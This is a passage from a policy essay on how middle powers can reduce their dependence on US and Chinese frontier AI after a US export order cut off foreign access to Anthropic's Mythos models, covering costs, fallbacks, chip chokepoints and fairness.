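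Beijing presents its own offers as open to everyone. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that its spokeswoman Mao Ning responded to the declaration by calling AI "a shared asset of humanity" and objecting to "exclusive groupings". Besides the free models and Xi's proposed cloud platform, China has Huawei, which is expanding in Europe and Latin America (Hindustan Times, *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft*). But China is short of AI chips, so it can't offer hardware on the American scale. A country that wants both good models and plenty of chips may end up running Chinese models on American hardware, which would leave it partly dependent on both countries.

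### How allies reacted to the June order

When the June order cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models, European officials complained but did not retaliate. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and that Europe needed more technological sovereignty, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

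European researchers agreed that the order was a warning but disagreed about how to respond. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to build and run capable models of its own. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Mythos. He wanted governments to secure access through contracts, tie those contracts to investment in data centres, and back them with credible trade threats.

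On 25 June, while the ban was still in force, 35 countries signed an American-led statement on the opportunities of AI at a Pax Silica meeting in Washington. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists the European Union, Germany and the Netherlands among Pax Silica's members by then. Helberg said at the meeting that Washington was carefully managing the release of its most advanced models to keep friends and partners from being attacked. But the ban had also kept those partners from using the models for defence.

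The first easing, a day later, did not help allied governments. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that it covered the foreign employees of the approved American organisations. For the next four days, a British engineer at an approved American company could use Mythos 5, but a British government agency apparently could not.

There is little public evidence that allied governments changed course after the order. The European Union's main legislative proposal, the Cloud and AI Development Act, is meant to keep foreign states from deciding whether Europe can use important AI. But according to Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026), the proposal came out before the order, so it can't have been a response. Britain, Japan and South Korea signed the San Francisco Declaration five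 months later.

The mild reaction is easier to understand given how little the order harmed them. It lasted 18 days, and IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) points out that the models were so new that probably no European company had built its business around them. A similar order in 2030 might halt work in factories and hospitals.

### The price of a frontier model

Mistral is the best-known attempt to build leading models outside the United States and China. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, mostly from ASML. But Jonas Geiping, a researcher in Tübingen, told The Decoder's source that Mistral had "fallen far behind" over the past two years. He blamed conditions that would hold back any European company, above all a lack of electricity and large data centres.

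The policy writer Anton Leicht estimates that a group of allied countries would need about $500 billion over four years to build a frontier model, and that every six months of delay adds about $100 billion. Reed, who summarises an interview with Leicht, says he doubts the project will happen. It would spend an average of $125 billion a year, or about as much every six days as Mistral raised in one funding round.

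Whether such a project is worth the money depends on how likely a cut-off is and how much damage it would do. Suppose the group produces $20 trillion a year, roughly as much as the European Union, and a year without frontier AI would cost it 5 per cent of that, or $1 trillion. Spending $125 billion a year on a model that prevented the whole loss would be worthwhile if the chance of a year-long cut-off were above 12.5 per cent a year. If the model prevented only half the loss, the chance would have to be above 25 per cent. Apart from Leicht's estimate, these numbers are illustrative. The calculation leaves out any income from selling the model and the influence over Washington that other countries would gain from having their own model.

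Leicht has argued both for and against middle powers building frontier AI. In *Import Imperatives*, he says that they can't build it and warns that a country with weaker AI than its enemies will be less secure. In *The Moonshot*, he still counts himself among the critics of building, but sees growing evidence that frontier AI is essential and that the United States is unreliable. If both are true, he thinks a country that wants real independence has to compete at the frontier, and that anything cheaper is "sovereignty theatre".

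Even $500 billion would not buy complete independence, because most of the chips would still be designed in America. The US government could refuse to license them once it saw the project as a threat to its lead.

### Cheaper ways to depend less

Many analysts recommend a more modest approach. *Against Comparative Advantage* supports the plans of Germany and Japan to build their own models, but as a fallback that nobody can switch off, with American frontier models remaining the first choice. Suppose a fallback cost $5 billion a year and kept enough services running to prevent a fifth of the $1 trillion loss. It would be worth the money even if the chance of a cut-off were only 2.5 per cent a year. Leicht's worry about security still applies, since an older model may be good enough for a tax office but not for defending a power grid against the newest AI.

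An open-weight model is the cheapest fallback. Ukraine chose Google's open-weight Gemma as the basis for its national language model. A Ukrainian contributor to a Tony Blair Institute report writes that sovereignty means owning "the adaptation layer", the part that fits a model to local needs. But Google could stop publishing new versions, and Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen told European journalists that nobody should count on companies to keep releasing open weights. Chatham House, a British think tank, also warns that relying on open models can be a form of dependence.

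Joining a bloc costs less but restricts a country's freedom more. In February 2026, India became the tenth country to join Pax Silica and affirmed a commitment to "pro-innovation" regulation, according to News India Times' *United States and India sign Pax Silica Declaration* (2026). Israeli official Erez Askal defends the arrangement as "Collaborative Sovereignty" in Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026). He argues that countries can become technologically sovereign only through alliances.

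Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) includes a more far-reaching option, in which a country commits itself fully to one superpower in return for guaranteed access. The June order is a serious problem for this option because it made no exception for Britain, Japan or any other close ally. A guarantee would be worth much more if the superpower stood to lose something by breaking it, as Röttger proposed.

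Smaller countries can also pool their money. Through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, founded in 2018, the European Union and its neighbours buy supercomputers together. Their largest, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 chips, but these come from the American company Nvidia, and scientists in many fields share the machine. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wants an "Airbus moment" for AI, a joint European effort like the one that created the aircraft maker. Airbus, founded in 1970, did not deliver more planes in a year than Boeing until 2003. It had time to catch up because customers keep aircraft for decades, whereas an AI model can be outdated in months.

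Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* suggests pooling only what needs scale and concentrating on AI for regulated sectors such as transport, health care and telecommunications, where buyers may care more about security and legal control than about price. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) adds that models close to the frontier are good enough for most uses. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* advises leaders to secure access to frontier AI rather than try to own every model and data centre. This is sensible advice for a country that mainly wants economic growth, but it helps much less if the country fears a hostile superpower or an ally that might change its mind.

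### Using the chokepoints they hold

Several middle powers control steps in the chip supply chain that the United States can't do without. The Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan has TSMC, and South Korea makes most of the high-bandwidth memory. Japan makes many of the chemicals and machines that chip factories need. If these four acted together, they could eventually stop American companies from getting new AI chips.

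So far, the Netherlands has mostly used its position to support American policy. In 2019, under American pressure, it held back the licence ASML needed to ship its most advanced machines to China. Using that position against the United States would be much harder. ASML's machines contain light sources made in California, so the United States could respond by stopping production in the Netherlands. Japan and South Korea also rely on American troops for their defence, and Taiwan relies on American weapons.

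Timing also favours Washington, because an American order can switch off a model within hours. If ASML stopped deliveries, the shortage might take years to become serious, since existing factories would keep making chips and existing data centres would keep running.

Using a chokepoint can also weaken it. In July 2019, during a dispute about wartime forced labour, Japan tightened export controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. South Korea responded by funding domestic production and finding other suppliers. Japan lifted the last of these restrictions in 2023, but by then its customers relied on it less. Leicht warns that the United States could respond in a similar way, by rebuilding a missing industry at home.

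Chokepoints are therefore more useful for bargaining than for an embargo. Leicht recommends deals in which middle powers provide data centres or advanced manufacturing in exchange for access to frontier models. These deals would be easiest to get while American companies still urgently need what these countries make. South Korea, for example, could offer long-term supplies of memory chips in return for a promise that its hospitals and cyber defenders won't lose access to American AI without notice. Washington might well agree, because South Korea would be asking to keep using American AI, which need not threaten the American lead in building it.

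### Whether two states may decide for everyone

If only the United States and China could build frontier AI, they would decide its values for billions of people who have no say in either government. China requires AI services to uphold core socialist values, and an official at the US Department of Commerce wants the world's AI infrastructure "built on American technology, standards, and values". The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* says that middle powers don't control whether or how AI gets built. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, has said that "there is no such thing as happy vassalage", as Chatham House reports.

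Having fewer holders reduces the danger of accidents and leaks, as defenders of a duopoly can argue, but it increases the danger of domination, because each additional holder makes it harder for any one state to impose its will. Suppose each holder has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, as in the earlier example, and the yearly chance of someone using AI to dominate the world is 2 per cent divided by the number of holders.

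| Holders | Catastrophe | Domination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.1% | 2.1% |

With these invented numbers, two holders are as dangerous as ten, and four are safer than either. If catastrophe were ten times as likely per holder, one or two holders would be safest. The defence therefore depends on facts nobody knows yet, and the two governments judging it would benefit from accepting it.

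The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is also unequal, but about 190 countries have joined it, most of them voluntarily, and any member can leave with three months' notice. Brazil and Malaysia never agreed to the November chip rule and can't opt out of it. If Washington and Beijing imposed a joint ban without other countries' consent, it would be no more legitimate than that rule.

The treaty also calls peaceful use an "inalienable right". The June order took away peaceful uses along with dangerous ones. Washington's export programme offers peaceful access, but as a product that Washington can withdraw. Geiping argues that AI is integrated into the economy in a way that nuclear weapons are not, so a cut-off in a diplomatic dispute could do serious economic damage. A country that accepts a foreign model, unlike one that accepts a foreign reactor, may also have to accept some of the developer's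 values unless it can retrain the model.

The nuclear powers have done a poor job of keeping their promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The world has about 12,000 warheads, down from some 70,000 in 1986, but all five recognised powers still have nuclear weapons. Partly out of frustration, 122 countries voted in 2017 for a treaty to ban them altogether. The two AI leaders have not made even a weak promise like this. MIRI's draft would be fairer to outsiders than a duopoly because it would also bind the two leaders, but neither has accepted it.

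Fairness also affects whether a ban would work. In Coe and Vaynman's account, the nuclear system depended on most countries complying willingly. Countries that saw an AI ban as a way to keep them dependent would have more reason to smuggle chips or shelter a secret project.

Guaranteeing supply could make dependence more acceptable. Since 2019, the International Atomic Energy Agency has kept a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan. Countries can draw on it if they lose their normal supply for political reasons and meet the agency's safety and inspection conditions. A neutral body could similarly hold a copy of a frontier model and run it for countries that lost access. But the copy would be another target for thieves, and unlike reactor fuel, it would be out of date within a year or two unless the supplier kept replacing it.
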